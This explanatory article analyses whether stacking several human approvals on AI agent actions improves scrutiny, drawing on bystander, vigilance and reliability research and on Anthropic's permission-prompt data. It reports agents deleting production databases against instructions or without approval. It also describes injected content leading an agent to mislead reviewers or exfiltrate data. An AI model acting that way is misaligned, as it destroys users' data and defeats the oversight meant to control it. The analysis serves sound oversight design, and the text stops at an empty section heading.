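# Multiple human approvals for AI agent actions: more scrutiny or less responsibility?

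## What approval gates for AI agents are and why people stack them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending payments, rather than only giving answers. Many organisations put an approval gate before some of those actions, so that a proposed action waits until someone allows or rejects it. Approvals are stacked when an action must pass two or more human gates in sequence before it runs. Banks, hospitals and software teams used second signatures long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence on whether they help comes from those fields.

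Suppose a company tells its agent to cut database costs. The agent finds a large table that no program has read for thirty days and proposes a command to delete it. The operator, who runs the agent from day to day, sees the command and a one-line summary, "remove unused table", and approves. The team lead then sees the same command and summary, plus the operator's name, and approves too. A few weeks after the command runs, the finance department starts its quarterly invoicing and finds that the table it needs has been deleted.

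The operator's signature was supposed to show that the operator had checked that the command targeted the right database and table and deleted nothing beyond what the task required. The lead's was supposed to show that the lead had checked whether the company could do without the table at all. The operator checked the command properly. But nobody asked who used the table, because the operator thought that was the lead's job and the lead, seeing the operator's approval, assumed somebody had already asked.

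In the deletions that made the news, the agent usually acted before any human had approved the action. In April 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had acted without permission. The hosting company, Railway, confirmed in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* that it had restored the data. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this during a declared freeze on changes and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

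An approval gate is software outside the agent that blocks a command until an approval arrives. The Replit agent had only an instruction to ask first, which is text in the agent's input and works only as long as the agent follows it. A second approver would not have changed the outcome, because the first had no way to block the command.

### How a gate holds an action

Most current agents consist of a language model inside a program that gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as the name of a tool and the text of a command. The program executes the request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. Each executed request is an action. An approval gate is a check between the request and its execution. The program compares the request with a set of rules, then runs it immediately, refuses it, or pauses and prompts a person for approval.

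Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found much the same design across the major platforms in their report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The agent pauses, a person gets structured information about the action, and work resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Platforms differ in which decisions they allow. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a plain confirmation and also a mode that hands control back to a person, who can change the parameters or add context before anything runs. Editing is useful with one approver but becomes awkward with two, because if the team lead alters the command after the operator approves it, the operator has approved a command that never ran, and the chain needs a rule for sending it back.

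The approver normally sees a command, a summary or a plan, and each leaves something out. A command is exact but doesn't show who depends on the table. A summary is easier to read, but it usually comes from the agent proposing the action. Bengio and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that exploit this, in which hostile content leads an agent to show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary. A plan gives the most context but the least detail, because it is approved before most of the commands exist.

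One approval can cover a single action or a whole plan, even within the same product. In Manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to its maker, Anthropic. In plan mode, the agent researches and proposes changes, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can then review each edit or let the work proceed in auto mode, where a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, though Anthropic advises against relying on it in place of review for sensitive operations. So "a human approved it" can mean that someone read the exact command, or that someone approved a plan an hour earlier and a classifier allowed the command. An auditor should find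 out which of these each approval in a chain means.

Two people can also review in parallel. Both get the request at the same time, neither knows what the other has decided, and the action runs if both agree. On paper the rule is the same as for gates in sequence, since either person can stop the action. What differs is what the second person knows. In a sequence, the mere arrival of the request tells the team lead that the operator said yes, even if the software hides the operator's name and comments. The lead's review is then a primed review, one made after learning what to expect or what an earlier reviewer concluded. Parallel review makes an independent review possible, in which each person judges without knowing what the other found or decided. It costs more, because both people spend time on requests that the first alone would have rejected. (Some systems send a request to several people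 and run the action as soon as any one of them approves. That is a single approval with a choice of approvers.)

### What a further approver is for

Organisations add approvers for at least four purposes, and a policy that just calls for "a second approval" tends to blur them.

The most common reason to require a second approval is to catch mistakes. This works only if the second person examines the action and notices something the first did not. The approval chain in the invented example failed to do this.

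Another reason to stack approvals is to stop a dishonest or reckless insider. The second approver does not have to be better at spotting problems than the first, but must be someone the first cannot command or persuade. With a single gate, an operator with a grudge can tell the agent to delete the table and then approve the deletion. If a team lead must also approve, the operator at least has to show the deletion to someone else, though this lead might not have refused it, given how the honest request went through.

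Insider risk is one reason for the four-eyes rule, under which no important action takes effect until a second person has approved it. The English name matches the German *Vieraugenprinzip*, which the West German government used in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über das Kreditwesen* (1975), a banking bill that followed a series of bank collapses. The word may be older. In the bill, it meant that every bank must have at least two managers, not that every transaction needs two signatures. The bill also made banks report any large loan granted without a prior unanimous decision of the managers. Until then, supervisors were not told about loans that one manager made alone if the others agreed to them afterwards.

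Another approver can also add expertise the first one lacks, but rank is a poor guide to who that should be. The team lead was on the same team as the operator and knew roughly what the operator knew, while the person who knew about the quarterly invoicing worked in finance and wasn't in the approval chain.

The last purpose is to record who answers for the decision. An approval can do this even when nobody reads the request, because the log records a name and a time either way. In the invented case, the approvals were properly recorded and the table was still deleted. An organisation that adds approvers mainly to satisfy auditors may satisfy them without preventing any more bad deletions than before.

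### Two expectations about the second signature

People who add an approver after an incident usually expect each reviewer to catch some of what the last one missed. If they are right, each added approver raises the chain's catch rate. A catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that a reviewer, or a whole chain of reviewers, stops. Adding approvers also causes delay and more false rejections, where a reviewer blocks an action that was harmless and wanted.

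The rival expectation is that each approver relies on the others. The operator looks less closely because the lead will also check, and the lead does the same because the operator already has. The chain might then catch no more than one careful person would, and possibly less. In the extreme, this becomes rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to rejection. The first expectation can also fail even when everyone tries hard, because reviewers with the same training who read the same summary tend to overlook the same faults. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind does little to reduce these correlated misses.

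Two of the reasons to expect weak review, approval fatigue and automation bias, apply even with a single approver. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many approval requests. Bengio and colleagues report that Perplexity and Anthropic, in submissions to the US government, both named it as a core vulnerability because users get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny. Stacking can make the fatigue worse, since each action that needs two approvals prompts two people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. It does not depend on the number of requests. An approver can show it even on the first request of the day, because the agent has been right before or its summary reads well.

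The other two reasons apply only when other people are involved. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others share that duty. The founding experiment is by Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put New York University students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them broke into what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané offered several explanations: the duty is shared, any blame is shared, and each listener can suppose that somebody else is already acting.

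The 1968 paper's most useful calculation for choosing between one approver and two gets less attention than its other results. Each student was less likely to help when others were listening, but more listeners also meant more possible helpers. With both effects combined, the victim was about as likely to get help from one bystander as from two, and considerably less likely to get it during the first minute with five. Approvals are similar in that one person's rejection is enough to stop an action, and on these figures a second approver would add next to nothing. I would not apply the result that directly. The groups were small (13 students thought they were alone), and the difference in speed between students with no other listener and those with one was not statistically significant. The students also faced a sudden emergency that nobody had assigned to them, whereas an approver has a named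 duty and a prompt on the screen.

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) had students at Ohio State University shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so that they could not tell whether anyone else was shouting. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed others were shouting too, so poor timing or coordination could not explain a drop in volume. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed one other person was shouting, and at 74% when they believed five others were.

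Reading a database command is very different from shouting, but Latané and colleagues also cite a 1977 study of a more similar task. People in it reported putting less thought into judging poems and editorials when they were one of several unidentifiable evaluators. Psychologists have since looked for loafing among people who monitor automation. One explanation in the 1979 paper is that nobody can credit or blame an individual whose effort can't be separated from the group's total. An approval log shows who approved an action but not how much effort they put into checking it. A lead who spent twenty minutes tracing what reads the table and a lead who clicked at once may leave the same entry apart from the time. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* adds a later explanation, from work by Karau and Williams in 1993, that people ease off when their contribution seems redundant. A second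 check on something a competent colleague has just approved can easily seem redundant.

Asking the approvers probably won't settle which expectation fits a given chain. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. A planted test is more direct. Testers give the reviewers a known-bad action, set up so that approving it has no real effect, and see whether anyone stops it.

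## How much one approver catches

To work out what a second approver adds, a designer first needs to know how often one approver catches a dangerous action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's August announcement that an automated check would take over most approvals in its coding agent, reports a direct test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, where Claude Code asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but had not been told which behaviour counted.

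Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved and allowed 6 that the tester had rejected. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see the command, or how many testers got past 50 prompts. If people who click fast also get through more prompts, part of the drop comes from there being more of them in the later group, not from growing fatigue.

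### What the 13.6% measures

With this many testers, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger doubt is whether the figure applies to people at work. The testers were not looking after their own code, and a destructive command in a disposable environment destroys nothing that anyone needs. A developer who will have to restore the files has more reason to read the prompt. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. The study had no comparison group working on real projects, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

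Anthropic was also launching a product that the result supported. The announcement does not list the planted dangerous commands, and the catch rate depends heavily on how obvious they were. All of them appeared in requests to run a command, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people review payments or plans. The announcement also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, which would show how well they told them from dangerous ones.

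Earlier results from Anthropic suggest that a careful person can do better. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Some of those cases were in the set only because an employee had noticed the problem and refused. The report called the switch to the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 13.6% is better read as an estimate of what people catch when they click through approvals as usual than as the most a person can catch.

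Some evidence also comes from real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which answers part of the objection about the testers. But auto mode was optional at the time, so different kinds of people may have chosen each mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

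Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 overstepped them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action allowed 96 of the 238 oversteps they saw, a catch rate of 60%. Thirty of those 96 were the same mild case, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that case, the catch rate is 68%.

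In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, caught 45% of the malicious requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected |
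|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, coding | one planted prompt per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software, everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers, office tasks | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the people who did them. Still, a designer who takes the 60% catch rate from a short experiment full of bad requests and applies it to a developer's fortieth prompt of the afternoon will probably overestimate how much the approver will catch.

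### What approval rates can and cannot show

Everyday use shows how often people approve commands, but not what share of bad commands they catch, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were bad. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

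They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 995, which is an approval rate of 99.5%, higher than the one that looks suspicious. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate rejects 30 requests, and those 30 may include all five dangerous ones or none of them. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and the rate of false rejections is *f*, then

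approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When *p* is tiny, the catch rate barely affects the approval rate, which is roughly 1 − *f*. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse harmless requests.

Someone who rejected 3% of all prompts at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones. Testers who met the dangerous command early caught it 17% of the time, so they could tell it apart from the rest to some degree. Those who met it after 50 prompts caught it 5% of the time, which is hardly better than random refusal. The comparison is loose because the 3% rejection rate comes from Claude Code's users, not from the testers.

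Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. This suggests that people read plans, which come less often and are written in ordinary language. But people also reject plans because they would prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans get through.

All these rates leave out actions that users were never asked to approve. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An auditor who calculates an approval rate from the log should first find out which actions no person reviewed.

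### Repeated prompts

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps arriving without consequences. Security researchers documented this habituation long before people had to approve AI agents' commands. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when they looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study of Android phones, in which few users paid attention to the permission screens or understood them. Habituation varies in strength, though. A large 2013 field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's design greatly affects whether people heed it.

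An agent's permission prompts have most of the features that breed habit, since the same box appears with the same buttons and only a line or two of text changes. A fall from 17% to 5% over a session is consistent with habituation, but it could have other causes. Software practitioners describe something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey. How closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time and fatigue.

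Yan's experiment gives a reason to be cautious about asking for approval less often, because people who got fewer prompts were no stricter. One group decided on all 18 actions. In another, an AI model allowed 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. Participants in another group wrote their own rules beforehand (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then got 10.9 prompts on average. When an overstepping action came up for approval, the people who decided on everything allowed it 40.3% of the time, those with the AI filter 46.1% and those with their own rules 66.8%.

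The result for the rule-writers calls for caution because Yan extended recruitment for that group alone after random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Eighteen actions in about eleven minutes are also too few to tire anyone. The experiment does show that people given fewer prompts don't automatically give more attention to the ones that are left, but cutting prompts might still help over a long working day.

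### Rare danger

An approver can also miss things because there is rarely anything to find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

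Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure how the rarity of targets affects detection. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. A simple miss rate combines the two. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported more extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

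For an approval gate, this would mean that a person can be able to recognise a dangerous command and still approve it, so teaching approvers what dangerous commands look like would do little good. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers get similar feedback, since nearly every command they approve runs without breaking anything.

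The clearest evidence from people doing their real jobs comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old cases, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. The setting changed as well as the rarity of cancer, since the first reading took place in the clinic and the second in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should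 have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Dangerous agent commands may be rarer still, and people seem to miss very rare items much more often. Players in a game who looked for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

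A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the trials, a question on the screen asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of target rarity. However, the participants reported on their own attention, and the task was dull by design. If drifting attention is the main cause, shorter reviewing shifts should help approvers more than instructions to be stricter.

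Instructions to be stricter reduce misses but increase false alarms. In one experiment, Kunar and colleagues showed 500 mammograms, 20 of them with cancers, to people without medical training. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancers from those without did not improve. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses, which supports the suspicion that participants with nothing at stake perform below their best.

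None of these miss rates applies directly to approvals. A searcher has to find something small in a crowded picture, while an approver has the whole command on one screen but may not understand it. In Yan's experiment, people with the AI filter allowed nearly half of the bad requests even though 7 out of 10 requests they saw were bad, so rarity can't explain those misses.

### Trust in the agent's proposal

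Automation bias could explain some of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested it with 2,784 people in the United States who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus.

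Having to supply the correction made people accept more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured about a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably than people who liked automation. The finding about effort applies directly to approval gates, where approving usually takes one click and rejecting often means explaining what the agent should do instead. When refusing takes more work than approving, people will probably refuse fewer commands, including ones they should refuse.

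The bias is not always large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw an AI's advice. One group switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of the relevant cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The switching rates may be low partly because participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an approver starts from the agent's proposal and may never form a separate view.

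The results also depend on who takes part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four studies that didn't find it had experts doing work that fitted their jobs. On this evidence, Anthropic's testers may well have trusted the agent more readily than developers do in their own projects. But experts still miss things that rarely appear, as the radiologists did.

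### What the prompt leaves out

Even an alert and sceptical approver can only judge what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness not yet shown to cause damage. Failures of the user's review contributed to 105, the model to 168 and the program around it to 218. Many reports involved more than one cause.

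The 105 cases contain two different problems. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, often after tiring of hundreds of prompts per session, so nobody reviewed those actions. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). Prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the files. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chained script that tested whether the file existed, edited it and then searched the result. The user had to decode the script to know that it would change only that word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

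Zhong and colleagues can't give a catch rate, because people post about disasters and not about the dangerous commands they refused. The labels also came partly from an AI agent, whose output the researchers reviewed by hand. The collection does show that more careful reading would not have helped in some cases.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to improve the prompts. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent created the file.

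Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different prompt. The group that saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. This fell to 43.3% in the group that also saw the exact details of the command, and to 32.5% in the group that saw those details plus the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as in the log, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in plain words. It approved 24.2%. The drop from the short description to the log is large, but the further drop from stating the effect might be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

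Better prompts have drawbacks. Approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the stated effect. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the stated effect. At a hundred requests a day, the log would take up about 37 more minutes of an approver's time. Few people will keep spending that time if nearly every request turns out to be harmless. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk once violations are rare, but their experiment could not test for it because half of the requests were bad.

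A prompt can also give the right kind of information over the wrong period. In the invented database case, the operator would have seen the quarterly invoicing job if the prompt had listed every program that read the table in the past year, not just in the last thirty days.

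## Calculating what a second or third approver can add

Suppose that every approver has the same chance, *d*, of catching any harmful action, whatever the others have missed. A harmful action then gets past one approver with probability 1 − *d*, and past *n* approvers with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. So

chain catch rate = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Catch rate of each approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
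|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (paid testers, coding) | 25.4% | 35.5% |
| 45% (volunteers, office tasks) | 69.8% | 83.4% |
| 60% (people outside software, everyday tasks) | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, and Yan measured the three lower rates for single approvers. A second approver adds *d*(1 − *d*) to the catch rate. That gain peaks at 25 percentage points, when each approver catches half of the harmful actions. It is smaller with very good approvers, because the first leaves little to catch, and with poor ones, because the second misses most of what is left. At the testers' 13.6%, a second approver adds about 12 points and a third about 10. An organisation would need 16 such approvers in a row to match the 89% that the auto mode classifier reached alone.

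Real chains usually do worse than this, mainly because approvers tend to overlook the same actions.

### When approvers miss the same things

Engineers faced this problem in safety systems that run two separately written programs side by side. If each program fails on one demand in a thousand, multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail on one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments that ruled out this calculation. Some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. A second program can still help a great deal, but multiplying the rates overstates how much.

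The same thing happens with people, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that of 100 harmful commands, 80 contain a technical mistake, such as the wrong database, and 20 are technically sound but delete something the business needs. An operator who misses 5% of the technical mistakes and 80% of the business ones misses 4 + 16 = 20 commands. A second operator with the same skills, reviewing separately, misses on average 0.2 of those 4 and 12.8 of those 16. Together they let 13 through, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates of 20% would give 4. A third similar operator only reduces this to about 10.

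Someone from finance, who misses 80% of the technical mistakes but only 5% of the business ones, could replace the second operator. This person would miss 65 of the 100 commands working alone, but only 4 would get past both them and the first operator. The finance reviewer is therefore a much better second approver than the second operator, although they miss far more commands on their own. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an organisation shouldn't simply pick the person with the next-highest catch rate.

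Designers rarely have such a breakdown, so they need a cruder way to estimate the overlap. Nuclear engineers use formulas from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980 draft; final edition 1983), which cover five levels of dependence between two human actions. In the table, *N* is the probability that the second of two reviewers would miss a harmful action when working independently. The table gives the probability that this reviewer misses a harmful action that the first has already missed, with an example in which each reviewer working independently would miss 20% of harmful actions.

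| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | The same, if *N* = 20% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 20% | 4.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 60% | 12.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20.0% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five formulas to one with a single adjustable number, the degree of dependence *a*. For approvals, *a* is the share of the second reviewer's usual catch rate that disappears on actions the first reviewer missed. It is 5% at low dependence, about 14% at moderate and 50% at high. For two equally good approvers,

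chain catch rate = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)*d*.

The two operators in the invented example have an *a* of about 56%, slightly worse than high dependence, without any contact between them.

Dependence between reviewers matters most when the reviewers are good. If each misses 1% of harmful actions, two independent reviewers both miss about one in 10,000, but two with high dependence both miss about one in 200. If the reviewers are as weak as the testers, high dependence lowers the share of harmful actions the pair catches only from 25.4% to 19.5%.

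The percentages assigned to the levels are judgements. Swain and Guttmann tried other spacings and chose this one because it gave believable error rates for nuclear plants, and they called the values interim. Yang and Park report that engineers have used the values unchanged for more than forty years, and they found no documented technical basis for them. Yang and Park's own first estimates come from students running a simulated reactor, with *a* ranging from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so these figures are weak evidence about one person checking another.

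The advice on choosing a level of dependence is more useful than the exact percentages. Swain and Guttmann thought a check was very rarely fully independent of the work it covers. They expected more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and advised analysts unsure between two levels to choose the higher. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through an accident in which one operator handles the safety panel while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. They judge that the operator on the phone would catch about half of the other operator's mistakes, and class this as high dependence.

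An operator and a team lead seem at least as dependent as that when they read the same summary and the lead knows the operator has approved. High dependence is a sensible assumption for such a pair until someone measures it.

The handbook's method probably overestimates how much a third approver adds. It counts only the influence of the step immediately before, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. Applied to the three operators above, it predicts that 8.5 of the 100 harmful commands get through. The true figure is 10.25, because commands that two people have already missed are harder to catch than those that one person has missed.

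### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can directly estimate the dependence between their judgments. The classifier missed 116 commands. The testers caught 6 of those (5.2%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

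If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the chain would have reached 90.5%. Yang and Park's formula turns the counts into a degree of dependence:

*a* = 1 − 5.2/13.6 ≈ 62%.

That lies between high and complete dependence. The 5.2% is based on only six such catches, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, which puts *a* between roughly 20% and 80%. The range is wider if many testers saw the same few commands.

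Reversing the order gives a very different *a*. The testers approved 910 of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 800 of those, or 87.9%. This is almost its usual rate, so *a* is only about 1%. The chain stops the same 943 commands in either order, but the second gate's contribution differs. Adding the classifier to a person raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%, while adding a person to the classifier raises it by 0.6 points.

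Anthropic compared the two gates on the same commands and did not run them in sequence. A person placed after the classifier would see only the commands it let through, so dangerous commands would be about nine times rarer. The person would also know that each command had already passed an automated check. Both changes could reduce the number of catches below six. A specialist who reviews only a handful of important actions might do much better than the testers, but the study did not include any such specialists.

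### Less effort and longer queues

So far each approver has worked as hard in a chain as alone. If both ease off because someone else is also checking, the second gate can lose its whole benefit. Two independent approvers catch no more than one did if each one's catch rate falls from *d* to

1 − √(1 − *d*).

| Catch rate of one approver working alone | Fall that cancels the gain, independent approvers | Fall that cancels the gain, high dependence |
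|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 48% | 31% |
| 60% | 39% | 21% |
| 90% | 24% | 8% |

If two approvers would each catch 90% alone, the pair does no better than one of them once loafing lowers each person's rate to 68.4%, a drop of about a quarter. If each would catch 13.6% alone, the rate has to fall to 7.0%, a drop of about half. Loafing therefore does the most harm where a lone reviewer is good, and organisations are most likely to have good reviewers on the actions they care about most.

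Suppose two 90% reviewers each lost 18% of their catch rate, matching the drop in effort in Latané and colleagues' shouting experiment when people believed they had one partner. Together, the reviewers would still catch 93% if their reviews were independent. With high dependence they would catch 83%, which is worse than the 90% caught by one reviewer who felt solely responsible.

Workload can have the same effect on approvers who don't slack, because requiring a second approval roughly doubles everyone's queue unless the organisation hires someone. For example, two people who handle 80 requests a day can read 40 each if each request needs one approval, but each of them reads up to 80 if every request needs both.

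The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% late in it. Two approvers who each catch 5% catch 9.75% together, even if their misses are independent, so one fresh approver catching 17% does better. Two approvers match or beat one fresh approver if the longer queue leaves each of them catching at least 8.9%. This comparison is close to a worst case, because fatigue may not explain all of the testers' decline and the first requests of the day get fresh attention whether there are one or two approvers.

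The time a second review takes might also be better used to improve the first. Two people reading the short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would together spend about 32 seconds per request and catch at most 70% of the malicious ones if they judged independently, or 57% with high dependence. Single reviewers whose prompt stated the combined effect of the earlier steps caught 76% in 33 seconds, and rejected 14% of harmless requests, compared with 16% for the independent pair. The groups were small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests improving the prompt before adding a second reviewer.

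### Harmless actions that a chain blocks

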